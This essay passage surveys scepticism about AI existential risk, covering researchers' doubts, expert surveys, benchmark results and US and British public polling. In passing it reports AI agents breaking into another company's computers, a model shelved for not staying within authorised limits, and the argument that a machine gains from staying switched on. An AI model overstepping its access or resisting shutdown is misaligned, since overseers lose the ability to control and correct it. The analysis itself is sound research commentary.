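In 2009, an AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Horvitz and Selman (2009) report in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that its members suggested reassuring people outside the field by explaining why radical outcomes were unlikely and why scientists felt comfortable. They describe the people who expected an intelligence explosion as futurists and science-fiction authors. According to AAAI, Ng, Etzioni and Dietterich all sat on the panel. Sceptics had little need to defend their doubts then, because AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

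Scepticism about superintelligence needs more defence now. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, writes that the alarmism of Silicon Valley's "doomers" became the dominant way of talking about AI within weeks. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf the summer had been "totally frustrating". But in January, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) had called Yann LeCun's doubt that bigger language models will lead to superintelligence "more or less consensus".

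Both descriptions can be right, because Jordan and LeCun were talking about different doubts. The AAAI survey found that many academics still doubt that bigger language models are enough. Sceptics could once take their doubts about the danger for granted, but now they have to defend them.

Some sceptics have also had trouble at work. LeCun said at Davos that his views on language models made him unpopular at Meta, which was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres to build such models, Fortune (2026) reports. Timnit Gebru says Google fired her in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. Neither was excluded from the profession. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026), and UMBC's *AAAI webinar* lists Gary Marcus and Rodney Brooks among the speakers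 the association invited to discuss AI's image and reality. But these people are famous, and a doctoral student with the same doubts might face worse consequences.

### What the sceptics doubt

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. He told an audience at Brown that planning requires a "world model", which predicts the results of an action, and that a system has to learn that model from images, video and other data as well as text. He called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS".

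Yann LeCun also doubts that a machine would want to rule us. According to the French trade site Developpez (*Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*), he thinks that people evolved a drive to dominate and that intelligence alone doesn't produce one. Safety advocates answer that a machine needs no such drive, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

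LeCun often makes both points together, but his doubt about language models is only temporarily reassuring, because AMI Labs is trying to build the world models that he thinks could succeed where language models fail. If it succeeds, his case for safety will depend on those machines' goals and whether people can control them. He also has a commercial reason to say that his competitors are on the wrong path, though he may still be right.

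Marcus doubts that systems built mainly on neural networks are reliable, and he disputes companies' claims to have reached AGI. But he signed the 2023 call for a six-month pause and has asked Congress for regulation, because an unreliable system can do a lot of harm. LeCun has campaigned against much of the regulation that safety advocates want. At the VivaTech conference he accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

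The linguist Emily Bender and Gebru object to the idea of AGI itself. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. Bender and Gebru also argue, on political grounds, that people who treat a text generator as a mind pay less attention to the company that built it, the workers who labelled its data and the people it harms.

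In a 2024 article with the philosopher Émile Torres, Gebru also argued that engineers can test a bridge or a medicine because they know what it is for, but a system meant to do everything has no defined use to test it against. She and Torres conclude that nobody can show such a system to be safe, so nobody should try to build one. Yudkowsky would agree that nobody should try, but his reasons rest on a belief in superintelligence that they reject.

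Jordan objects partly to the vocabulary. He calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and has complained since 2019 about how people use the words "artificial intelligence". He also says that many of the young people who resign from AI companies aren't really engineers, and that they claim to give up money when they already have their stock options. That description doesn't fit Coxon well, since he had trained models and left Anthropic before any of his shares there vested.

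### "Deniers" and "doomers"

Roman Yampolskiy says he first used the term "AI risk denier" in 2015. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists insults that critics had aimed at safety advocates, including "AI weenies", "fearmongers" and "technopanic". Yampolskiy calls sceptics very smart and ethical people but also compares denial of AI risk to denial in history, healthcare and biology.

He gives several reasons why people become sceptics. Some know little about AI, others know AI but not AI safety, and others haven't read the literature or know only weak versions of its arguments. Some have a financial interest or are professional sceptics. He doesn't include people who have read the best arguments and found a flaw in them, although he spends much of the paper answering sceptics' objections.

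The usual label for people who warn about superintelligence is "doomer", which began to lose its meaning as it spread. In May, Fortune (2026) used it for people who were gloomy about new graduates' job prospects, not about extinction. LeCun prefers "LLM-pilled" for people who think that bigger language models lead to superintelligence, and calls them "hypnotized". He compared people who would block AI because they consider it dangerous to the opponents of the printing press. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic's chief executive "deluded".

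All of these labels explain why someone holds a belief without identifying what is wrong with it. Field worried in 2025 that names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" were making the debate tribal. Calling someone a "denier" also implies that the scientific question is already settled.

### The comparison with climate change

Yampolskiy adapted his definition of AI risk denial from one of climate change denial. He defines it as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". This definition requires a consensus, and evidence strong enough to make doubt unreasonable.

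Climate science has both broad agreement among researchers and physical evidence. A 2013 review of nearly 12,000 scientific abstracts found that 97% of those that took a position agreed that people were warming the planet. Scientists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and they can measure the gas and the warming.

Yampolskiy's evidence of consensus is mainly open letters and the formation of industry groups. One of the letters, from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, didn't mention extinction, and another was about autonomous weapons. The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence, but they show widespread concern rather than agreement.

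A researcher can accept that AI systems misbehave, sometimes seriously, and still doubt that one will take over the world, so even a perfect consensus about misbehaviour would not be a consensus about takeover. Climate scientists likewise agree that people are warming the planet but not that warming will cause human extinction, and someone who accepts the warming but doubts the extinction isn't a climate denier.

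Yampolskiy thinks it is pure denialism to deny the risks of existing systems, but he concedes that "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. By that standard, few people in this dispute are deniers. LeCun, Marcus and Gebru, for example, all accept that existing AI can cause harm.

A follow-up, *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), applies "denialist" differently, to people who maintain that AI's benefits far outweigh any potential risks. This is an odd use of the word, since it would include someone who had weighed the risks carefully and found them smaller than the benefits.

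A safety advocate could reply that we should ask only specialists, as we ask climatologists rather than physicists in general about the climate. Yampolskiy makes a similar point by comparing AI researchers who comment on safety to a cement expert giving advice about emergency exits. But many people enter AI safety because they are already worried, so their agreement tells us less than agreement among climatologists does. People become climatologists for many reasons, and climate science was well established before warming became a public cause.

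The comparison with fossil fuels and tobacco has also become less convincing. Yampolskiy expected people in the AI industry to play down the danger because their salaries depended on it. Some still may, but in 2026 several of the most prominent warnings came from the heads of AI companies, and critics accused them of exaggerating for money. The same financial interest doesn't explain very well both playing down the danger and warning about it.

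Waiting for certainty can be harmful whether the danger is a warmer climate or a machine that people can't control, so that part of the comparison is sound. Field makes this point about scepticism, but adds that undue alarm could also lead to bad outcomes and missed opportunities. We can accept both claims without calling anyone a denier.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, in May and June 2022. They asked the researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. Researchers may keep quiet about a view because they don't realise that most of their colleagues share it.

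The results cover 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, so those respondents may have got their impression of the field from the same loud arguments.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average guess |
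|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% |
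| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 36% | 37% |

Respondents to the survey were most mistaken about how many people believed that scale was enough. Their average guess was 47%. They guessed by choosing a range, such as 0–20% or 20–40%, and Michael and colleagues counted each guess as the middle of its range, so the average would have been 10% if everyone had chosen the right one. A large majority doubted that scale was enough, and many of them apparently didn't know they were in the majority.

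The average guess about catastrophe was almost exactly right. This is some evidence that researchers weren't hiding a fear their colleagues didn't suspect, and that talk of doom hadn't convinced them that everyone else was afraid. But the average could be accurate even if most guesses were wrong. If a third of respondents had chosen 0–20%, a third 20–40% and a third 60–80%, the average would still have been about 37%, and two-thirds of them would have been wrong.

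The 36% is the share of respondents who agreed that catastrophe is plausible, not an estimate of P(doom). A researcher who sees a 2% chance of catastrophe might call it plausible, and so might one who sees a 50% chance. The statement also isn't limited to superintelligence, so a faulty missile-warning system that started a war would count. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions, because people decide how to build and use it.

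About 83% of respondents rejected the claim that scaling would be enough, but 58% wanted researchers to make AGI a priority. Many respondents must therefore have doubted the industry's favourite method while still taking its goal seriously.

All of this was before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It reports 303 complete responses, collected between November 2024 and January 2025, from researchers in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% considered current language models intelligent, a smaller share than for ants but a larger one than for amoebas. About 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent.

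About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Students may become more sceptical with experience, or the field may become less sceptical as senior researchers retire.

Højer and colleagues asked respondents whether their peers shared their idea of intelligence, and 35% weren't sure. The survey didn't ask about catastrophe or have people guess percentages. Doubts about language models survived the arrival of ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have checked whether researchers still judge one another's fear of catastrophe correctly. They might easily overestimate it after September 2026, when so many insiders spoke up at once.

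### How the sceptics' predictions have done

Sceptics have a poor record of predicting specific things that language models wouldn't be able to do. In January 2022 LeCun said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, just before several years of rapid progress in deep learning.

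Hard tests haven't stayed hard for long either. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao, who is not a sceptic about AI in general, expected the problems in FrontierMath, a new benchmark, to be too hard for AI for several years. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added an even harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, and the best system solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

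The ARC puzzles test sceptics' claims more directly, because they are meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, tests of generalisation such as ARC were the most popular measure of intelligence, though only 37% of respondents chose them. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, in March 2026. The best frontier model at the time scored about 0.5%, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra reached 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, so sceptics can still argue about how much of the result is due to the model itself.

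LeCun has become more careful about how he describes AI's limits. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Those are large exceptions, and AI systems are themselves made of software.

LeCun's main claim, that scaling up language models won't be enough to reach human-level intelligence, is harder to judge because companies now also train them by trial and error, connect them to tools and let them work for hours. If such a system reached that level, LeCun could say that scaling alone hadn't done it, while his opponents could say that it was still a language model. Michael and colleagues noted the same difficulty with their own question in 2023, when the best models already combined greater scale with newer techniques.

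A prediction is easier to check if it says only what a machine will do, not how people will build it. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI wouldn't manage more than two of five tasks by 2029. The tasks included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's recent manuscripts, many of which come with computer-checked proofs, suggest that AI may manage the proof task. It seems less likely to manage the cooking. At Davos LeCun cited the lack of domestic robots, and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, as evidence that AI still doesn't deal well with the real world.

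Doubts about reliability have held up better than doubts about test scores. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", but Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Marcus could cite Astra as another unreliable product, and Hubinger could cite it as a system its makers couldn't fully control.

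High scores also haven't produced as much useful work as one might expect. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

AI progress shows little sign yet of sustaining itself without people. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, after speeding up earlier that year. This evidence fits Klainerman's doubts about self-improvement, but it can't rule out a later intelligence explosion, since the process that Chan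 and colleagues describe begins only when AI does nearly all of the research.

### Faster progress and existential risk

A person who doubted the danger only because AI was weak now has less reason to doubt it. But the argument for existential risk also depends on the claims that the goals of powerful systems will conflict with ours and that we won't be able to stop them. A high score in mathematics is little evidence for or against either claim.

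Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of superintelligence this century, a 40% chance that its goals would conflict with ours if it arrived, and a 25% chance that we couldn't stop it if they did. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%

If recent progress convinces this person that superintelligence is certain, the answer rises to 10%. Their estimate has doubled, which is a serious change, but they still think that catastrophe is unlikely. (The numbers are invented.)

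The other two probabilities may change as well. Faster progress could raise both by leaving less time to learn how to control these systems, while better AI might lower them by helping with safety research. To find out, we would have to look at what the systems do when their instructions conflict with an easier way to succeed, and whether people catch them in time. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence of that kind. LeCun's mistake about the table is a reason to trust him less on what language models can learn, but it isn't evidence about whether a machine would try to take over.

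## Polls and experiments with the public

When pollsters ask the public whether AI will end humanity, the share who appear worried ranges from about 7% to about 75%. Much of that range comes from how pollsters ask the question.

### Polls that name the danger

YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo between 23 and 27 October 2025, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Respondents had first answered at least 30 questions on other subjects, such as grocery prices, the government shutdown and President Trump's new ballroom, and 59% had said the country was on the wrong track. That pessimism may have carried over into their answers about AI, though this poll can't show how much.

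Several pollsters asked the public about AI risk after the industry's warnings of September 2026. For Politico, the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, about a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these figures together and wrote that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*). The sum is right, but it doesn't show that about two-fifths of those people chose "moderate".

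Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports a higher figure, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Because the question includes both "could" and "potentially", respondents would need some confidence that there is no such threat to say they were not concerned.

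Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post in October, got a much lower figure by asking which risks were high. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). The Ipsos figure probably deserves a little more weight than YouGov's because Ipsos recruits this panel at random, whereas people sign up for YouGov's.

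Two YouGov polls from 2023 show how much answers can depend on a question's wording. In one, YouGov reported that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The other, in July, surveyed 1,001 voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that three in four of them believed AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity's existence. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far within the year, and it is easier to believe that something could eventually be a threat than to worry that it will kill everyone.

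The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% |
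| YouGov for Yahoo | October 2025 | At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
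| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15%, above the median AI researcher's estimate, should tell YouGov or The Argument that extinction is unlikely. She could still tell Public First that the risk is moderate or significant, and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. She would count as alarmed in some of these polls and calm in others.

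The results are closer together if we compare only the stronger answers. In the Politico poll, 37% called the risk significant or the outcome almost certain, while 33% told Ipsos the risk was high and 27% told The Argument that extinction was likely. So roughly three Americans in ten seem to think the danger is large, and a majority think it is real enough to worry about. The Yahoo result fits less well, perhaps because "destroy humanity" can mean something short of extinction and respondents can choose "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

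People who worry about AI may be worried about humans misusing it rather than about a machine takeover. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same order in a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Some of Quinnipiac's 73% were probably thinking of armies or terrorists.

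Views of the risk differ somewhat by party. According to the Express Tribune, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% of each group chose "almost certain". The gap was wider in the Ipsos poll, where 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

People who say they understand AI are more worried about it, which doesn't fit the theory that the fear comes from ignorance. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, rising to 49% among those who claimed to know a great deal about AI. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and may not have done so accurately. Age may also explain part of the link. In August 2025, 34% of people under 30 told YouGov that they understood a great deal about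 what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over, and younger people were also more likely to name AI as a cause of extinction.

### What people name by themselves

In that August survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% chose robots or AI. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). A zombie apocalypse got 3%, so a few people were joking or clicking at random, but too few to explain the figure for AI.

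Ten weeks later, the same company found that 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks AI will more likely than not cause human extinction must consider it the most likely cause, because humanity can only die out once and no other cause could also be above 50%. That person would have chosen AI from the August list. Unless opinion shifted a lot in those ten weeks, at most about 16% can have held that belief. Most of the 53% must have meant something weaker by "likely" or something milder by "destroy".

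The limit of three choices doesn't explain why so few people chose AI. Those who gave an answer chose 2.3 causes on average, so many could have added AI and didn't. The limit does distort comparisons between groups. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%), the reverse of the Ipsos result, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

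Even fewer people mention AI when they have to think of the causes themselves. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the British population.

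| Cause that people in Britain named | Share |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI or robots | 9% |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked a similar open question, and about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. When YouGov had people choose from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities notes that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have given about two, which should have made every share higher in Rethink Priorities' open question. The share naming climate change did rise, from 38% in YouGov's poll to 58%, but the share naming AI fell.

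Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a pollster's list and realize it is an acceptable answer. The first explanation seems likelier because people have little reason to be embarrassed on an anonymous form, though neither poll tests it.

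The 9% leaves out British people who think AI could wipe us out but worry more about other threats. A person might give AI a 15% chance and still leave it off because she thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and the climate are each more dangerous. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. That median is higher than the one AI Impacts gets from researchers. But many of the Americans surveyed had probably never thought about the question, and in Karger's experiment, reminding people how rarely lightning kills anyone cut such estimates enormously.

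Even the British question told people that the subject was extinction. The Argument's poll also asked a more ordinary question, which was what voters' top two issues were, and 6% named AI. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought so but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to make almost no difference to whether an American treats it as a political priority.

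The "don't care" in Jain's title is a little too strong, since voters could choose only two issues and may have used both on rent and hospital bills. Researchers responded similarly when UCL let them name only one worry. But it is hard to believe that a quarter of voters hold the view the way they hold one about petrol prices.

### Sincere, or selling something

In the Politico poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to the Express Tribune. Another 26% said the leaders make such statements as marketing, so that AI products appear more powerful or important.

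Many people think AI leaders are sincere without trusting them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. If the two polls describe the same population, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but still think they mean what they say about extinction. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports an earlier YouGov poll in which large majorities thought companies were encouraging the use of AI to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities also saw scientific progress as a motive, so people can attribute both good and bad motives to the same company.

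Some Americans see a risk from AI without believing that the leaders who warn about it are sincere. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders were sincere, at least one in eight must be in this group. Their position is reasonable, because an insincere warning can still be correct.

Politico's question omits the simplest form of the hype charge, that the leaders are sincere but wrong. It also makes people choose between belief and marketing, though an executive could fully believe the warnings and also notice that they help the share price. Separate questions on whether the warnings are honest, whether they are exaggerated and whether they help to sell AI would reveal much more about what people think.

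People who reject a warning don't necessarily think it is hype. When pollsters showed Americans the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, 59% agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority and 26% disagreed. In a follow-up asking why, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems were more important, 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, 22% said it wasn't a threat yet, and only 3% brought up science fiction.

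### Slower, but how much slower

Poll results on what to do about AI depend on the options offered. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already "good enough" and continuing it for the benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who accept a pause when the only alternative is to continue apparently prefer something milder.

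The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, reports that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That is well above Politico's 48%, even though Politico polled after the summer's break-ins and the Institute polled before them. The Institute's wording may have raised support, since few people want to oppose proof of safety. The Institute also found that few Americans expect expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI, so the public's support for caution doesn't depend on a belief in an intelligence explosion.

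Two polls found that most Americans would prefer slower AI development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026. In that poll, 55% said slowing down AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

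Wanting to slow AI down isn't evidence that someone fears extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said he didn't know where AI was going to land. A pollster could reasonably count him as worried about jobs, worried about killer robots or undecided.

Conversely, at least 15% of Americans in the Politico poll saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but didn't choose a pause. Some may think a pause wouldn't work, or that China would ignore it. Others may not have connected the two answers.

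### Headlines and the distraction hypothesis

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

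Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others headlines about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others headlines about AI's benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about a future catastrophe and about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about present harms. Even after reading these headlines, participants were much more worried about present harms than about a future catastrophe.

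The experiments were large enough for finding no effect to be informative. Assuming each of the three divided its 3,600 people equally among the three kinds of headline, a comparison of two groups of 1,200 would usually detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Field's comparison of readings, with about 22 researchers for each text, could easily have missed an effect several times as big. If one set of extinction headlines made readers noticeably less worried about bias or jobs, Hoes and Gilardi should have seen it.

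But a participant can say she is very worried about extinction without being any less worried about bias. Respondents to the Associated Press poll could also rate several concerns highly. About eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A government with limited time and money can't prioritize both as easily when it chooses which bills to debate.

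Lennard and the other writers who call extinction talk a distraction mainly complain that it takes up hearings, column inches and research funding. They rarely claim that it makes readers indifferent to discrimination. An experimenter could test their complaint on the public by asking participants to divide a fixed budget among AI problems after reading the headlines. If extinction headlines moved money away from bias and fraud, that would support the critics' complaint. A series of worry ratings can't detect such a shift.

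The comparison group is also a problem. By the time of these experiments, the public had already been exposed to the 2023 extinction statement and the coverage that followed. If that coverage had already distracted people, it would have distracted those who read about AI's benefits just as much, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it. The experiments measure only the effect of adding a few headlines to several years of coverage.

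Even so, this is the best evidence available on the psychological version of the distraction hypothesis, and it goes against the claim that talk of extinction stops ordinary people from caring about present harms. Critics who still make that claim need experimental evidence to support it.

### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction headlines don't move people to act, even if they make people more worried. The paper comes from the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Its writers take the extinction risk seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. That makes their result a little more credible, because it reflects poorly on the kind of warning that persuaded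 them.

A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message top marks.

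Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the low overall score for existential risk is unlikely to be due to chance.

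The paper describes this as a test of which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. But respondents only said which message was more compelling, and people often find a message compelling without acting on it. Focus groups for the same project give a reason to doubt that messages about jobs would do better in practice. Participants cared a lot about work but seldom connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

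A ranking also doesn't show whether the bottom theme is weak or just weaker than the rest, because one theme would come last even if all 18 messages were extremely persuasive. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a control group that read nothing, so their test can't show whether an extinction message has any effect. Hoes and Gilardi did compare groups, and found that extinction headlines at least raise concern about extinction.

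Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower its score a lot. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message in which somebody says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as the most and the least compelling about equally often. The scores also depend on how the themes are divided. For example, a message about a pathogen designed with AI's help might belong under weapons of mass destruction, even though such a pathogen could kill most of humanity and is what AI leaders have privately told reporters they fear most.

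Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction warnings fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't engage with dangers outside their own experience. Avoidance of death can't be the only reason, because the paper also describes an extraordinary public response to reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. The lack of personal experience explains both results better, since parents can picture a child alone with a phone but hardly anybody can picture a superintelligence.

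The paper recommends that campaigners talk about jobs and children to build support for policies that also reduce the larger risks. A sceptic might find this calculating, since people who fear extinction would be talking about chatbots and children because those messages persuade more people. The advice is less cynical if the campaigners worry about both extinction and the more immediate harms, as many people do.

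The public found warnings of extinction the least compelling of the six themes, which somewhat weakens the marketing argument because it suggests such warnings aren't an obvious way to excite people. But the test measured appeals for political action, and an investor who ignores a petition may still be impressed by a product that sounds powerful enough to cause extinction.

### One session, and then real events

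Participants who become more worried after reading a headline may not stay worried for long. YouGov's polling on whether AI could end the human race suggests that this kind of concern does fade. It stood at 46% in 2023, when the call for a six-month pause was in the news, and at 36% in late 2024. YouGov reported that by mid-2025 it was higher than in March 2025. A single poll or experiment therefore doesn't establish a settled public view, since concern may rise or fall within a year.

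The two experiments also didn't test whether extinction warnings affect the decisions of people who pass laws or award grants. The warnings could influence these decisions even if voters remain just as worried about present harms.

Both experiments also took place before the events of 2026. A reader in October 2026 may know that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers and that a senior researcher at Anthropic gives extinction a chance of more than 10%. The same headlines might alarm her more because they now seem realistic, or less because she has read many like them. They might also compete more directly with present harms for her attention, now that cyberattacks by AI agents count as both a present harm and a catastrophic risk.

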